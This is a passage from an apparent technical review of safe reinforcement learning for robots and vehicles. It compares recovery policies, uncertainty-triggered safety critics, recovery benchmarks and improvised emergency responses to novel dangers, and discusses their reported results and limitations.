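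Seo and colleagues' solution is to treat unreliable predictions as failures. They train an ensemble to predict the next state and measure its disagreement, u. The filter then gives each situation a safety margin:

$$\text{margin} = \min\{\ell,\ \kappa(\varepsilon-u)\}$$

Here ℓ is the margin with respect to known failures, ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ is a scaling factor. A negative margin counts as a failure. Suppose the model predicts that the car is safe inside the purple rectangle, with a margin of 0.8, but the disagreement is 0.9 and ε is 0.5. With κ equal to 1, the second term is −0.4, so the filter treats the rectangle as a failure. A fallback policy, trained inside the world model, learns to steer away from both known failures and situations that the model can't predict reliably.

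The limit ε is chosen so that a fixed share of the transitions in a separate set of familiar recordings passes. Like Richter and Roy's threshold, it therefore controls only the false-alarm rate.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on three tasks with camera images, in simulation and on a real robot arm. In one, a person played Jenga, the game of removing blocks from a tower, by controlling the arm remotely. The training data lacked most of the ways the tower could fall. The researchers report that the filter detected potentially unsafe situations early and steered the robot back to familiar ones. This is evidence that a robot can avoid some failures it has never experienced, although a falling tower was a known danger and only the way it might fall was new. The purple rectangle is closer to a new kind of danger, because nothing in the data showed what entering it would do.

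The drawback is that the filter treats anything it can't predict as dangerous, including a harmless part of the floor that no recording covers. The rectangle is also easier for the filter to handle than the fire shutter would be, because the rectangle doesn't move and the car can avoid it by staying in familiar territory. That would not help a robot already under the shutter.

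## Robot recovery policies in 2026

In the ordinary red-block task, Recovery RL's recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of the accidents. The robot must therefore be able to escape danger as well as detect it, but records of staged collisions contain few good escapes to learn from. Some newer systems learn from people or scripts that demonstrate how to get out of trouble, and in others the robot practises in a simulator.

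### Escapes that the records leave out

In *Recovery Chaining*, Vats, Jha and colleagues (2024) criticised methods that learn recovery from offline data alone. Designers using these methods estimate from recorded data which states are good, then train the recovery policy to return to those states. Vats, Jha and colleagues called such methods "brittle and pessimistic", because the estimate depends heavily on the quality of the data and keeps the robot close to what the data contain. They counted Recovery RL among the examples.

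The paper's system is for tasks that a robot normally performs with a fixed sequence of hand-written controllers, such as picking up a box, moving it and placing it on a shelf. After a failure, the recovery policy can move the arm itself or hand back to any of these controllers. When it hands back, a simulator runs the rest of the task and the policy receives a reward only if the task succeeds, so nobody has to estimate in advance which states are good.

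This training produced a recovery that the designers had not planned. A box that hits the edge of the shelf can twist in the gripper. The recovery policy learned to move the box deep into the shelf and then start the placing controller, which straightened the box by pressing it against the back wall. The designers had written that controller to start from outside the shelf, so an estimate based on ordinary runs would probably have ruled out starting it inside.

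The table shows how often the robot completed three simulated tasks:

| Task | Controllers alone | Recovery towards states learned offline | Recovery learned by trying the controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving bread between bins | 70% | 76% | 90% |
| Placing a box on a shelf | 51% | 56% | 83% |
| Placing a box on a cluttered shelf | 38% | 43% | 57% |

These results support the charge of pessimism, but only for the kind of offline data compared, which came from roughly 230 to 300 ordinary runs in each of the first two tasks. Vats and colleagues did not test Recovery RL itself, which learns from failures. Staying close to the data is also less of a fault when mistakes cause damage. Their recovery policy could explore freely because it trained in a simulator, and it practised only on failures they had already recorded there. On a real arm, a policy trained with a simulated box recovered in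 all five attempts with a box, all five with a mustard bottle and four of five with a can. This is encouraging for use with new objects, but 15 attempts is a very small sample.

### Predicting the next few steps

*Failure-Aware RL*, from January 2026, keeps the offline approach but uses better examples. Its robot has already learned a task from demonstrations and practises to improve. The method aims to prevent failures that a person would have to fix, such as breaking an object or letting a ball roll out of reach.

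For each simulated task, the researchers collected 20 moderately good demonstrations and 120 recovery trajectories, in which a script moved the robot away from a near-failure. They also collected 20,000 to 200,000 transitions from failed runs of the trained task policy. They added random noise to the policy's actions in these runs so that the failures would resemble those likely to happen in later practice.

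The recovery policy starts by imitating the 120 trajectories and then improves through further offline training. The failures help to train the safety critic, which in this system is a world model that also predicts whether a constraint violation will occur. Before the robot carries out an action, the model predicts the next H steps with the task policy in control and adds up the predicted violations:

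$$\text{risk}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{H}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{k}\,\hat{c}_{t+k}$$

Here ĉ is the model's prediction of the violation label at each step. Suppose a robot is pushing a puck towards the edge of its workspace, and the predictions for the current step and the next three are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.6. If γ_risk is 0.9, the risk is 0.81 × 0.1 + 0.729 × 0.6, or about 0.52. This exceeds a risk threshold of 0.3, so the recovery policy would take over.

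Recovery RL's critic has to learn the total risk of each state and action directly. The world model calculates it from single-step predictions, which may be easier to learn, but it can't predict danger more than H steps ahead. The researchers stopped training both the model and the recovery policy once practice began. They had too little failure data to keep adjusting the recovery policy.

They tested the system on FailureBench, a set of four robot-arm tasks that they adapted from an existing simulator. The table gives the average number of episodes with a failure in a million steps of practice, for the full system and for two versions with one part replaced:

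| Task | What counts as a failure | Full system | With Recovery RL's critic | With planning instead of a recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck to a target | Puck leaves the workspace | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Hit a ball into a goal | Ball leaves the workspace | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object to a spot behind a wall | Object hits the wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a vase | Anything hits the vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

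The full system had 43.6% fewer failure episodes on average, and up to 65.8% fewer, than the same practice without a safety mechanism. Failures were still common, happening about once every 295 steps in the wall task.

Recovery RL's critic led to 14% to 92% more failures than the world model. The difference was largest with the rolling ball, where looking ahead should help most. It was smallest with the vase, where the full system's results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

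The result for planning seems to contradict the earlier experiments, in which Recovery RL's planning version did better in the block tasks than the version that maps a state directly to an action, but the two comparisons differ in two ways. Recovery RL's direct version learned to escape using the critic, while the direct version here learned by copying 120 demonstrations. Recovery RL's planner also selected the least risky sequence of actions, whereas the planner here selected the most rewarding sequence among those it estimated to be safe enough.

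For the tests on a real Franka robot arm, people collected all the examples by remote control, which took 30 to 60 minutes per task. The arm had to push an object to a spot behind a wall, push another past a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and kick a ball across uneven turf. Over 50 practice episodes per task, failures fell by 73.1% on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 43.6% in simulation, because the researchers counted failed steps on the real robot instead of failed episodes, so an accident that lasts ten steps may count ten times.

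The researchers also report that the full system's performance improved by an average of 11.3% over its own score before practice. By the same calculation, the robot without a safety mechanism improved by 15%, but it started from lower scores, and the full system finished ahead in two of the three tasks. The safety mechanism therefore seems to have reduced performance only slightly, if at all, but the 11.3% is not evidence that it made the robot learn faster.

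The researchers designed the training failures to resemble the later ones, so these tests mostly covered new instances of known dangers. *Failure-Aware RL* leaves unseen types of failure to future work and suggests training larger world models on failures from many tasks and robots.

### A recovery policy that often fails

*Failure-Aware RL* argues mathematically that recovery also helps the robot learn its task, but the argument assumes that the recovery policy's actions are nearly always safe. *SafeExplorer* examines what happens when that assumption is false.

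In this system, designers define a safe region by the height and tilt of the robot's body, and the recovery policy takes over whenever the robot leaves that region. The region starts small and grows during training. The researchers trained the recovery policy beforehand in simulation by repeatedly starting the robot in random, often awkward poses and rewarding it for stabilising itself. Neither the rule for taking over nor the recovery policy is learned from records of accidents.

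They tested three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a flat plane; Ant, which has four legs; and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. The next table compares SafeExplorer with the same learning algorithm without a recovery policy:

| Robot | Falls without recovery | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the recovery policy | Reduction without those falls | Reduction with them |
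|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 255-fold | 21-fold |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 43-fold | 2-fold |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

Most of the reduction in falls on Ant disappears if we include the falls used to train the recovery policy. The researchers reply that these falls happen in a simulator or a controlled test rig, where they do little harm, and that one recovery policy can serve many training runs. If 40 runs share it, the reduction on Ant is 29-fold. Sharing helps a laboratory that trains the same robot repeatedly, but not someone who needs a new recovery policy for each machine.

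The Ant result looks weaker still beside CPO, another method in the study, which trains a single policy under a limit on falls and has no recovery policy to prepare. CPO had 838 falls on Ant, about as many as SafeExplorer had without counting its other 17,723. But CPO's robot was much worse at the task, scoring 1,153 against SafeExplorer's 2,698.

Ant's recovery policy was also the least reliable. The researchers attribute this to its training reward, which penalised strong motor commands even though the robot needs them to right itself. They have not tested whether longer training would help. Once this policy took over, it kept control for an average of 159 steps, or about 8 seconds of simulated time, compared with about 5 steps for HalfCheetah's policy.

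Two earlier methods of learning alongside a recovery policy did worse on Ant than using no recovery policy, with about 52,000 and 55,000 falls. One relabels actions as Recovery RL does, but it is not a fair test of Recovery RL because the researchers left out the safety critic and used relabelling with a kind of algorithm it was not designed for. The results still show that adding a recovery policy can make a robot less safe. The researchers describe a vicious circle in which the robot keeps returning to dangerous states, the recovery policy keeps failing, and the task policy never learns to avoid those states.

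SafeExplorer breaks this circle by having the task policy imitate only successful recoveries. If the robot tips over ten times and the recovery policy saves it seven times, the task policy copies the actions from only those seven. The rest of its training uses only the steps on which it chose the action itself. On Ant, SafeExplorer reached the researchers' target score in all ten runs, while versions that copied all recoveries or none reached it in at most two. When the researchers switched off the recovery policy for testing, the robot trained with SafeExplorer fell 90 times, compared with 939 for the robot trained without recovery.

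With the filter, the task policy also learned to avoid states that the recovery policy handled badly. The researchers took one training run with the filter and one without, and replayed the same recovery policy from every state in which it had taken over. In the run with the filter, it kept the robot up in 91.3% of 16,366 takeovers, leaving about 1,400 failures. In the run without the filter, it succeeded in 70.4% of 35,150 takeovers, leaving about 10,400 failures.

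These success rates can still overstate how well a recovery policy works, because many robots that leave the safe region would not have fallen anyway. Suppose the policy takes over 100 times, and the robot would have stayed up without help in 90 of them. If the robot stays up in all 90 of those cases but in only two of the other ten, the policy's success rate is 92%, even though the robot fell in eight of the ten cases where it needed help.

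The researchers therefore recommend a stricter test before any task training. Designers collect states in which the robot is already heading for a fall and measure the catch rate, which is the share of those states that the recovery policy can save in a single attempt. In the example, it is 20%. In a study of Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, the catch rate predicted how well a recovery policy would work during task training, unlike the policy's score from its own training. Policies that failed the test led to about three times as many falls as having no recovery policy, and the robot did not learn to walk properly.

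The catch rate is easy to measure and could also be applied to other recovery systems. But it covers only dangers that designers can already reproduce, so a policy that saves the robot from every stumble on a flat floor could still fail on ice.

### Handing over for lack of evidence

SafeExplorer's trigger depends on the robot's posture, so an open hatch would not set it off until the robot had started to fall in. Recovery RL's critic would give the hatch a low risk value without indicating that the value had no data behind it. Shithil and Liu built SEVI, whose critic outputs both an estimate of an action's risk and a measure of how little evidence supports that estimate.

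For each state and action, the critic produces four numbers: m, ν, α and β. The estimate itself is m, which the system converts to a risk between 0 and 1. The other three describe how far to trust it, with ν growing as the evidence for m grows:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} \qquad\qquad \text{lack of evidence} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The recovery policy takes over if either value reaches its threshold. In a task of inserting a USB connector into a motherboard, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for lack of evidence. Suppose m is −1.4, which gives a risk of 0.2, and α is 3 and β is 1. If ν is 10, the lack of evidence is 0.05 and the task policy keeps control. If ν is only 1, the lack of evidence is 0.5, so the recovery policy takes over even though the estimated risk is still 0.2.

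The critic learns from recorded violations using much the same recursion as Recovery RL. To discourage overconfidence, an extra penalty weighs errors more heavily when the critic assigns strong evidence to its estimate. This penalty applies only to recorded transitions, so training does not directly teach the critic to assign weak evidence to situations it has never encountered. Whether it does so depends on how the network generalises. Shithil and Liu tested this by training the critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 runs. Its estimated lack of evidence fell as the data increased, as it should, but the test is limited because all the runs came from one region of failures.

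An ensemble could provide a similar warning, but it needs several networks. On the real robot, SEVI's critic took 2.6 milliseconds per decision and an ensemble took 8.2. Either would have been fast enough, since the robot made only ten decisions a second. SEVI's critic also predicted unsafe runs more accurately than the ensemble in all three tasks, which is a better reason to prefer it.

The tasks were to pull the middle block out of a stack without bringing down the top one, to carry a nut to a peg, and to insert the USB connector. The table gives the average number of unsafe events while the robot was learning:

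| Task | No safety mechanism | Older critic, risk only | SEVI, risk only | SEVI, risk or lack of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle block | 270 | 220 | 234 | 154 |
| Nut | 450 | 358 | 360 | 310 |
| USB connector (real robot) | 56 | 35 | 32 | 15 |

The three versions with a safety mechanism all used the same recovery policy, so this is a good comparison of the signals. With risk alone, SEVI did about as well as the older critic, so nearly all of its advantage came from adding the second signal. Lack of evidence was not a good trigger on its own. It led to about 700 unsafe events across the three tasks, compared with 626 for risk alone and 479 for both together. The robot also did its tasks better with both signals, inserting the USB connector in 83% of final tests, compared with 66% with risk alone. The real-robot figures come from only three training sessions of three hours each.

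Shithil and Liu also tested the critic, which was designed to recognise the limits of its data, under fairly ordinary changes. They changed the appearance or set-up of the simulated tasks, and they added objects and rearranged cables around the motherboard. The share of unsafe runs that the critic detected fell from 92% to 73% in the block task, from 66% to 48% with the nut and from 82% to 57% with the USB connector.

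### An unfamiliar state and a familiar response

SEVI switches to a recovery policy when its critic signals a lack of evidence about the current state, but the recovery policy is based on no more evidence about that state than the critic is. People taught the policy by remote control, giving 150 demonstrations for each simulated task and 200 for the USB task, all starting near known failures. Training rewards the policy for reaching states with a low estimated risk and keeps it close to the demonstrated movements. Neither is a good guide in an unfamiliar state, because the critic has flagged its risk estimate there as unreliable and the demonstrations show how to recover from different states.

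How much this matters depends on the danger. If somebody leaves a screwdriver on the motherboard, lifting the connector away is probably sensible, even if the recovery policy learned to do it for another reason. But if the delivery robot under the fire shutter has a recovery policy that learned only to back away from walls, it may stay where it is, because there is no wall nearby.

The robot could also get stuck in recovery. Shithil and Liu reward the recovery policy only for low risk, to separate the decision to intervene from the choice of response. The policy therefore has no incentive to leave an unfamiliar place that seems safe, but the task policy regains control only when both signals are below their thresholds. Seo and colleagues trained their fallback policy to avoid unpredictable situations as well as known failures, which gives it an incentive to leave.

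The thresholds have a similar limitation. Shithil and Liu set them before online learning began, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs held out of training. The exact values mattered little in the tasks tested, since moving both thresholds by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9% in every task. But runs that contain only known failures can't be used to predict the critic's output for a new danger. If the critic gave the shutter a risk of 0.1 and a lack of evidence of 0.4, a threshold of 0.45 would let the robot carry on.

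One experiment did vary the response, testing two recovery behaviours in the USB task, Hit-and-Recover and Stuck-and-Recover. Adding the second signal roughly halved the unsafe events with either, so the benefit doesn't depend on one particular way of recovering. However, both behaviours were responses to known difficulties in that task. The unsafe events were also counted during ordinary training, and the tests under changed conditions covered only the critic's predictions, so it remains untested whether this recovery policy helps in an unfamiliar state.

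### What current benchmarks hold out

Testing that would require a benchmark that keeps some dangers out of the training data. *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests recovery unusually carefully, and its design makes clear which failures are new to the robot.

The benchmark is for vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robots have no separate recovery policy, so a single network has to do the task and recover from its own mistakes. The failures, which include missed grasps, dropped objects and collisions, are milder than most in this field, and the robot still has to finish the task.

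The researchers ran one such model in simulation, collected 629 of its failures, and kept 384 for testing. For each training failure, an annotator marked the interval in which things started to go wrong. A person then took over from ten random moments in that interval and completed the task by hand each time. This produced 2,400 successful recoveries, 2,320 of which went into training. The annotation took 5.4 hours and the manual control took 14 hours.

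In the main test, the simulator restored 240 of the held-out failures exactly, and each version of the model had three attempts at each. The original model recovered in 22.2% of attempts, and the version trained on the human recoveries recovered in 51.9%. A third version, given the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations, recovered in only 22.5%, so the improvement came from the recovery data rather than from extra training alone. The person succeeded in 88.8% of attempts on the training failures, so there is still much room for improvement.

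The recovery rate was 53.5% when the policy also learned from the failed runs and from estimates of how good each action was, compared with 51.9% without them. That difference is too small to count as an improvement. This suggests that demonstrations of escape were more useful here than examples of failure, but the evidence is weak because failed runs supplied only about 5% of the samples that trained the network's actions.

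After the recovery training, the model's success rate from normal starting positions fell from 43.9% to 14.0%. This was partly because the person had moved the arm slowly, so the model learned to move slowly too and often ran out of time. With ordinary demonstrations mixed into the training, the success rate fell only to 27.5%, but the recovery rate dropped to 45.3%.

In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) found a similar effect in another model of this type. Its success rate across ten tasks was 59.8% at first, 28.4% after training on recoveries alone, and 72.4% after training on recoveries mixed with the old data. On the five tasks with recovery data, the model trained on recoveries alone succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts. They explain that recovery data concentrate on a narrow set of difficult states and leave out most of what the robot already does well. A separate recovery policy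 avoids this problem, because training it leaves the task policy's network unchanged.

The held-out failures in *FailPoint-X* come from the same task configurations as the training failures, but with different random seeds. A random seed determines the details that vary from run to run, so the model may drop a mug at a different moment or in a slightly different place. These failures are new instances in the terms used here. The benchmark also has harder levels, with unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions, but the training data include recoveries from those levels too.

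According to Li and colleagues, two other recent tests vary the failures a robot faces. LIBERO-RECOVER restores recorded failures and shifts them slightly, while RePO-VLA introduces errors as the robot works. Neither adds a new type of danger. Li and colleagues sorted their own failures into seven types, which would allow a harder test in which a model is trained on six types and tested on the seventh. That would come closer to a new kind of danger, but some types occur mainly in a few tasks, which would make it hard to separate the effect of a new failure from that of a new task.

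## Inventing a response during the emergency

A 2021 experiment by Maguire and colleagues came closer to testing a new kind of danger than the recovery benchmarks of 2026 did. They blocked the road in front of a simulated car that could already drive round an empty town. The car had no recovery policy or fallback rule, so it had to find a response by trying out actions as it approached the obstacle.

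### The case against preparing a response

Maguire and colleagues consider situations so new that neither a learned safety critic nor the designers' idea of safe behaviour still applies. The agent's predictions become unreliable, and states that the designers marked as safe may now be dangerous.

More training would eventually produce a suitable policy, but the agent would have to meet the new danger many times first. If the danger is a collision, the agent needs a response the first time. The researchers conclude that this response has to come from data collected during the emergency.

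Those data come from the camera. The method chooses actions by an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which Richter and Roy's robot used only as an alarm. An action counts as good if it makes the view more familiar, or at least slows the rise in unfamiliarity. The method doesn't need to identify the obstacle.

### Forecasting the alarm

The autoencoder trained on 72,000 images from an hour of driving round the town without obstacles. After that it processed every frame from the car's front camera, 20 a second. A detector that waits for the error to cross a threshold wastes time, so this one makes a forecast:

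1. It fits a quadratic curve to the last 15 errors, which cover 0.75 seconds of driving.
2. It extends the curve 7 frames, or 0.35 seconds, into the future.
3. It raises the alarm if at least the last three forecast errors are all above the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 35, the current error is a normal 26, and the curve gives 36, 38.6 and 41.4 for the last three frames of the forecast. The alarm goes off now, about a quarter of a second before the actual error would pass 35. At 20 kilometres per hour, that gives the car an extra 1.4 metres in which to respond.

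The researchers chose a separate threshold for each of their nine tests, ranging from 29 to 38, after looking at the usual errors on that stretch of road. This makes detection easier than it would be for a car with one threshold for the whole town. According to the curve they fitted to errors in normal driving at the first test site, about 14% of ordinary images there have an error above 29. A single threshold of 29 would therefore risk frequent false alarms at that site, while one of 38 would delay the alarm at sites where errors are normally lower. The researchers report no false-alarm rate.

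### Thirty actions in a second and a half

Once the alarm goes off, the emergency module controls the car for 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds. Each action is two numbers between 0 and 1. One sets the pedals, from full braking at 0 to full throttle at 1, and the other sets the steering, from full left to full right.

The module judges an action by how much the error changes from one step to the next, after some smoothing. It doesn't use the error itself because, near an obstacle, the error may rise whatever the car does, though hard braking would still make it rise more slowly.

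To choose the actions, the module uses Bayesian optimisation, a search method for problems where each try is expensive. The search maintains a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, which predicts the result of an untried action from the results of similar ones. The model also gives a variance, which is larger for actions unlike any the car has tried. At every step, the module measures what the last action did to the error, updates the model and carries out the action with the lowest score. In the form for minimising, the score is:

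$$\text{score}(a) = \mu(a) - \sqrt{\beta\,\sigma^2(a)}$$

Here μ is the predicted change in the error, σ² is the variance, and β sets how much the search favours actions whose effects are uncertain.

Suppose the car has just braked gently, and the model predicts that braking gently again will raise the error by 0.50, with almost no uncertainty. It predicts that swerving right will raise the error by 0.52, with a variance of 0.01. At the first step β is 0.07, which would give the swerve a score of about 0.494, so the car would try it. From the sixth action onwards β is 0, and with the same predictions the car would brake. The module explores for about a quarter of a second and then uses what it has found. It also penalises older results more heavily, because an action that helped a second ago may not help now.

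Researchers had already used this kind of search on damaged robots. *Towards semi-episodic learning for robot damage recovery* (2016) allowed a six-legged robot at most 15 iterations. A damaged robot can often take a clumsy step without serious harm, but a bad attempt is much more dangerous for a car that is about to hit something.

### Nine obstacles

The researchers tested the method in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They put stationary obstacles in the car's path at five places in the town. An autopilot with its collision avoidance switched off drove the car until the emergency module took over. The table shows how often the car avoided the obstacle:

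| Obstacle | Method, 20 km/h | Random actions, 20 km/h | Method, 30 km/h | Random actions, 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green car | 80% | 10% | 82% | 5% |
| Garbage container | 65% | 20% | 90% | 25% |
| Motorcycle | 75% | 35% | 75% | 10% |
| Red car | 75% | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| Vending machine | 75% | 25% | 85% | 70% |
| Blue car, on a bend | 45% | 5% | 55% | 40% |
| Cash machine, on a bend | 75% | 30% | 70% | 25% |
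| Orange car, on a bend | 70% | 25% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Street sign, on a bend | 80% | 15% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Average | 71% | 24% | 68.8% | 25% |

With no emergency response, the car hit the obstacle every time, as expected, since the autopilot can't avoid collisions. Each obstacle had at least 20 runs at each speed, so the gap between the method and random actions is far too large to be chance.

The results at the two speeds are not directly comparable, because the detector raised the alarm at 20 km/h, while at 30 km/h the researchers started the response by hand, always at the same distance from a given obstacle. Away from the bends, the method avoided 82% of collisions at 30 km/h and 74% at 20 km/h, but this may be only because the manual start came earlier than the detector's alarm. The manual start also means that the 30 km/h results don't measure detection.

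Bends were harder at the higher speed, with a success rate of only 52%. The researchers explain that swerving to the inside of a bend takes much sharper steering than running off the outside, and the search sometimes chose the inside. Small obstacles were easier to avoid. The car avoided the street sign more than twice as often as it avoided the orange car at the same place.

The obstacles were a new kind of danger for this car, because nothing had stood in the road during training. Few other experiments in this field have exposed an agent to a new kind of danger. The tests are therefore evidence that an agent can improvise its way past a danger it has no examples of. But the obstacles were large and stationary, whereas the objection to prepared responses was mainly about events that unfold quickly.

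### What plain braking would have done

Random actions are a weak baseline because half of the pedal range is throttle, and the steering changes 20 times a second, so left and right turns mostly cancel out. A fallback rule that brakes as hard as possible when the alarm goes off would have been a better baseline.

The detector raised the alarm about 8 metres from the obstacle on average. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.6, a car needs about 2.6 metres to stop from 20 kilometres per hour and about 5.9 metres from 30. Plain braking would therefore probably have prevented most, and perhaps nearly all, of the collisions at the lower speed. Maguire and colleagues blame some of their failures on the late alarm, but 8 metres is about three times the stopping distance at that speed. The exploration at the start, which can include pressing the throttle, may have contributed more to the failures.

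This is a calculation, not a test result, and some alarms will have come later than the average. But the comparison would have been easy to run, since the module could choose full braking. The researchers even mention that some emergencies need only maximum braking. Others have treated emergency braking as a basic part of such systems. *SAFER* (Srouji, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) combined automatic emergency braking with reinforcement learning and a search for collision-free paths.

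The experiments therefore don't show that fallback rules fail in significantly novel events. A very simple rule could probably have handled the new danger they used. Richter and Roy's rule might have done well too, because it slows the robot down in response to the same kind of alarm. The comparison also left out learned recovery. But the researchers say they wanted to demonstrate a principle, not to build the best obstacle avoidance for a car.

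A test of the claim would need an emergency in which stopping is wrong, such as the delivery robot under the fire shutter. If the shutter is coming down in front of the robot's camera, reversing might bring more of the familiar corridor back into view, so the search could find that reversing helps. But if the shutter is directly overhead and out of view, the image doesn't change, so the alarm never goes off.

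### Whether a familiar view is a safe one

The method assumes that an agent becomes safer when its observations become more familiar. Maguire and colleagues illustrate this with an aircraft that descends too close to the ground, where the airflow around it changes (pilots call this ground effect) and makes it hard to control. If the aircraft climbs, it returns to conditions that its controller can handle. The assumption holds here because the air higher up is as safe as before and the aircraft can get back to it.

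The driving tests support the assumption less clearly. In some runs the car turned into the next lane, the obstacle left the picture and the error dropped sharply. The researchers count this as a return to a more familiar and therefore safer state, but the drop only means that the camera no longer showed the obstacle. The error would also drop if the car were about to scrape the obstacle with its side, or if it had swerved into the path of a lorry approaching from behind. A search that minimises the error therefore favours actions that turn the camera away from danger, and these usually, but not always, move the car away from it too.

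The assumption fails completely when something familiar becomes dangerous. Jonathan Balloch's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, includes such a case. An agent learns to cross a maze in which a pool of harmless lava offers a short cut to the goal. The lava then becomes deadly but looks the same. An autoencoder trained in this maze would reproduce the lava as well as before, so the alarm would not go off as the agent walked in. If something else nearby set off the alarm, the search might even steer the agent into the lava, because the view from there is familiar.

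Balloch's own system, WorldCloner, detects this kind of change by learning rules, such as "unlocking the door with the yellow key opens it", and treating a rule that fails twice in a row as a sign of novelty. This works even when nothing looks new, but it means the agent in the lava maze has to die before the system can detect a change.

### RECO: planning the way back in advance

Ponnambalam, Oliehoek and Spaan, in *Abstraction-Guided Policy Recovery from Expert Demonstrations* (2021), also assume that an agent should return to what it knows, but their system, RECO, works out the way back before deployment. It learns from records of an expert doing the task well, with no examples of danger. Ponnambalam and colleagues compare it to a shopper who is diverted by roadworks, heads for a street she recognises, and then follows her usual route to the shop.

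They explain the method with a taxi that moves on a grid, picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The taxi imitates the expert wherever it can. Suppose it reaches a square that the expert crossed only on trips with a different passenger or destination. Driving north has the same effect on every trip, so RECO ignores the passenger and destination and uses the moves from all the recorded trips to plan a route to the nearest square where the taxi can imitate the expert again.

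The system finds this route by solving a small reinforcement learning problem offline. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a state in the expert's records and nothing otherwise. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.95, a state three moves from the records has a value of 0.95³, or about 0.86. If a state's value is 0, the records contain no way back, and the taxi asks a person what to do.

On a grid with 500 states, an agent that only imitated the expert still had to ask for help in 60% of episodes after 150 demonstrations. RECO performed almost as well as the expert after about 80 demonstrations and hardly ever asked for help. On a grid with 3,600 states, RECO asked for help in fewer than 10% of episodes, while the imitator asked in more than 60%.

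In a second task, the agent had to steer through a space with walls, and the researchers deliberately left parts of that space out of the demonstrations. RECO did better than imitation once it had enough data. When the demonstrations could start anywhere, imitation came close to the expert after about 1,000 demonstrations, and RECO no longer had a noticeable advantage.

Ponnambalam and colleagues can guarantee a return to the records only if the recorded moves still have the same effects. That assumption is reasonable when the agent is lost, but not when its world has changed. In their example, construction work forces a self-driving car off its planned route. If the recorded way back runs through the building site, RECO will plan to drive through it. Because the agent doesn't learn after deployment, it will make the same plan again after a barrier stops it. In the experiments, the world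 stayed the same and only the agent's position was unfamiliar, so they covered new instances at most.

The emergency search would at least detect that driving at the barrier isn't helping, but it looks only one step ahead. Suppose a robot is in a corridor filling with smoke, and the only exit is beyond the smoke. Every metre towards the exit makes the view less familiar, so the search will tend to keep the robot where it is. RECO can plan many moves ahead, but only while the environment still matches its records.

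### Adapting after the emergency

An emergency response gives the agent more time, but the agent learns nothing from it. After the 30 steps, the task policy is unchanged, so the next blocked road is another emergency. To cope with a lasting change, the agent has to learn, which takes much longer.

Balloch measured how long agents took to recover in the maze after the lava became deadly. WorldCloner needed 1.07 million steps to get back to 95% of its final performance. DreamerV2, an established system with a learned neural world model, needed 1.05 million, and PPO, a standard algorithm without a world model, needed 2.08 million. At 20 steps a second, as in the driving tests, these are about 15 to 29 hours of experience. Solving a maze again is a larger task than avoiding one parked car, so the figures can't be compared directly with 30 actions, but they support the view that an agent needs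 something else to rely on while it relearns.

WorldCloner reduced computation more than it reduced the experience the agent needed. When one of its rules fails, the system corrects the rule and uses it to simulate further runs, which make up 40% of the policy's training experience. With a larger share of simulated runs, the agent did not recover its full performance. After the lava changed, WorldCloner updated its policy about 1.8 million times, compared with 756 million for DreamerV2, but it needed just as much time in the maze.

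The dissertation also compares eleven exploration methods and finds that agents adapt best if they act more randomly or deliberately seek variety. An agent that explores widely after the lava becomes deadly will find the new route sooner, but it may also step into the lava more often before it does.

*A-EMS*, the developers' follow-up to the emergency method, uses the same principle with 30 to 80 data points per response, again in simulated driving. At 20 actions a second, 80 data points would take 4 seconds, in which a car at 20 kilometres per hour covers 22 metres.

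*Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022) describes a larger system in which emergency reflexes were one of nine components. The full system learned to drive in CARLA in different weather, with different vehicles and on the opposite side of the road. It performed about 25% better than agents trained on single tasks and learned about 7.5 times as efficiently. These figures cover the whole system and don't isolate the reflexes' contribution. The weather and vehicles were changed conditions and driving on the opposite side was a new task, but none of these was a new kind of danger.

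Adaptation can be much faster if designers know in advance what is likely to vary. The glucose shield, for example, reweights learned patterns for each new patient. This approach fails when a patient's glucose changes in a way that no mixture of those patterns can reproduce.

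## Learning caution without examples of danger

Like the glucose shield, most of the other systems depend on people foreseeing danger, since someone has to mark states as unacceptable, stage accidents or write a fallback rule. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) object to this dependence in *Learning to Be Cautious*, arguing that nobody can list all the hazards of a realistic task in advance, and that safe behaviour is hardest to describe in complicated tasks, where safety guarantees would be most useful.

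Their example is a self-driving car that encounters snow for the first time. The road is more slippery and looks different. A person would slow down, but ordinary training gives the car no reason to. The researchers wanted an agent to learn for itself when to be careful and which actions are careful.

### Planning for the worst guesses

An ordinary agent learns a reward model, a network that predicts the reward for each action, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent has to rely on the network's extrapolation, but many networks can fit the same training data and still make different predictions outside it.

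Mohammedalamen and colleagues train an ensemble of reward models on the same data, each with different starting values and a different order of examples. Suppose four of these models have trained only on handwritten digits. Given a picture of a boot, they predict rewards of 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.8 for labelling it a 5. The agent can also ask for help, which has always earned 0.25. An agent that relies on the average prediction, 0.45, will guess, while one that relies on the lowest, 0.0, will ask for help.

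An agent that always goes by the single lowest prediction may be too timid, so the researchers use a method with an adjustable level of caution, k-of-N optimisation. It repeats these steps:

1. Draw N reward models at random from the ensemble.
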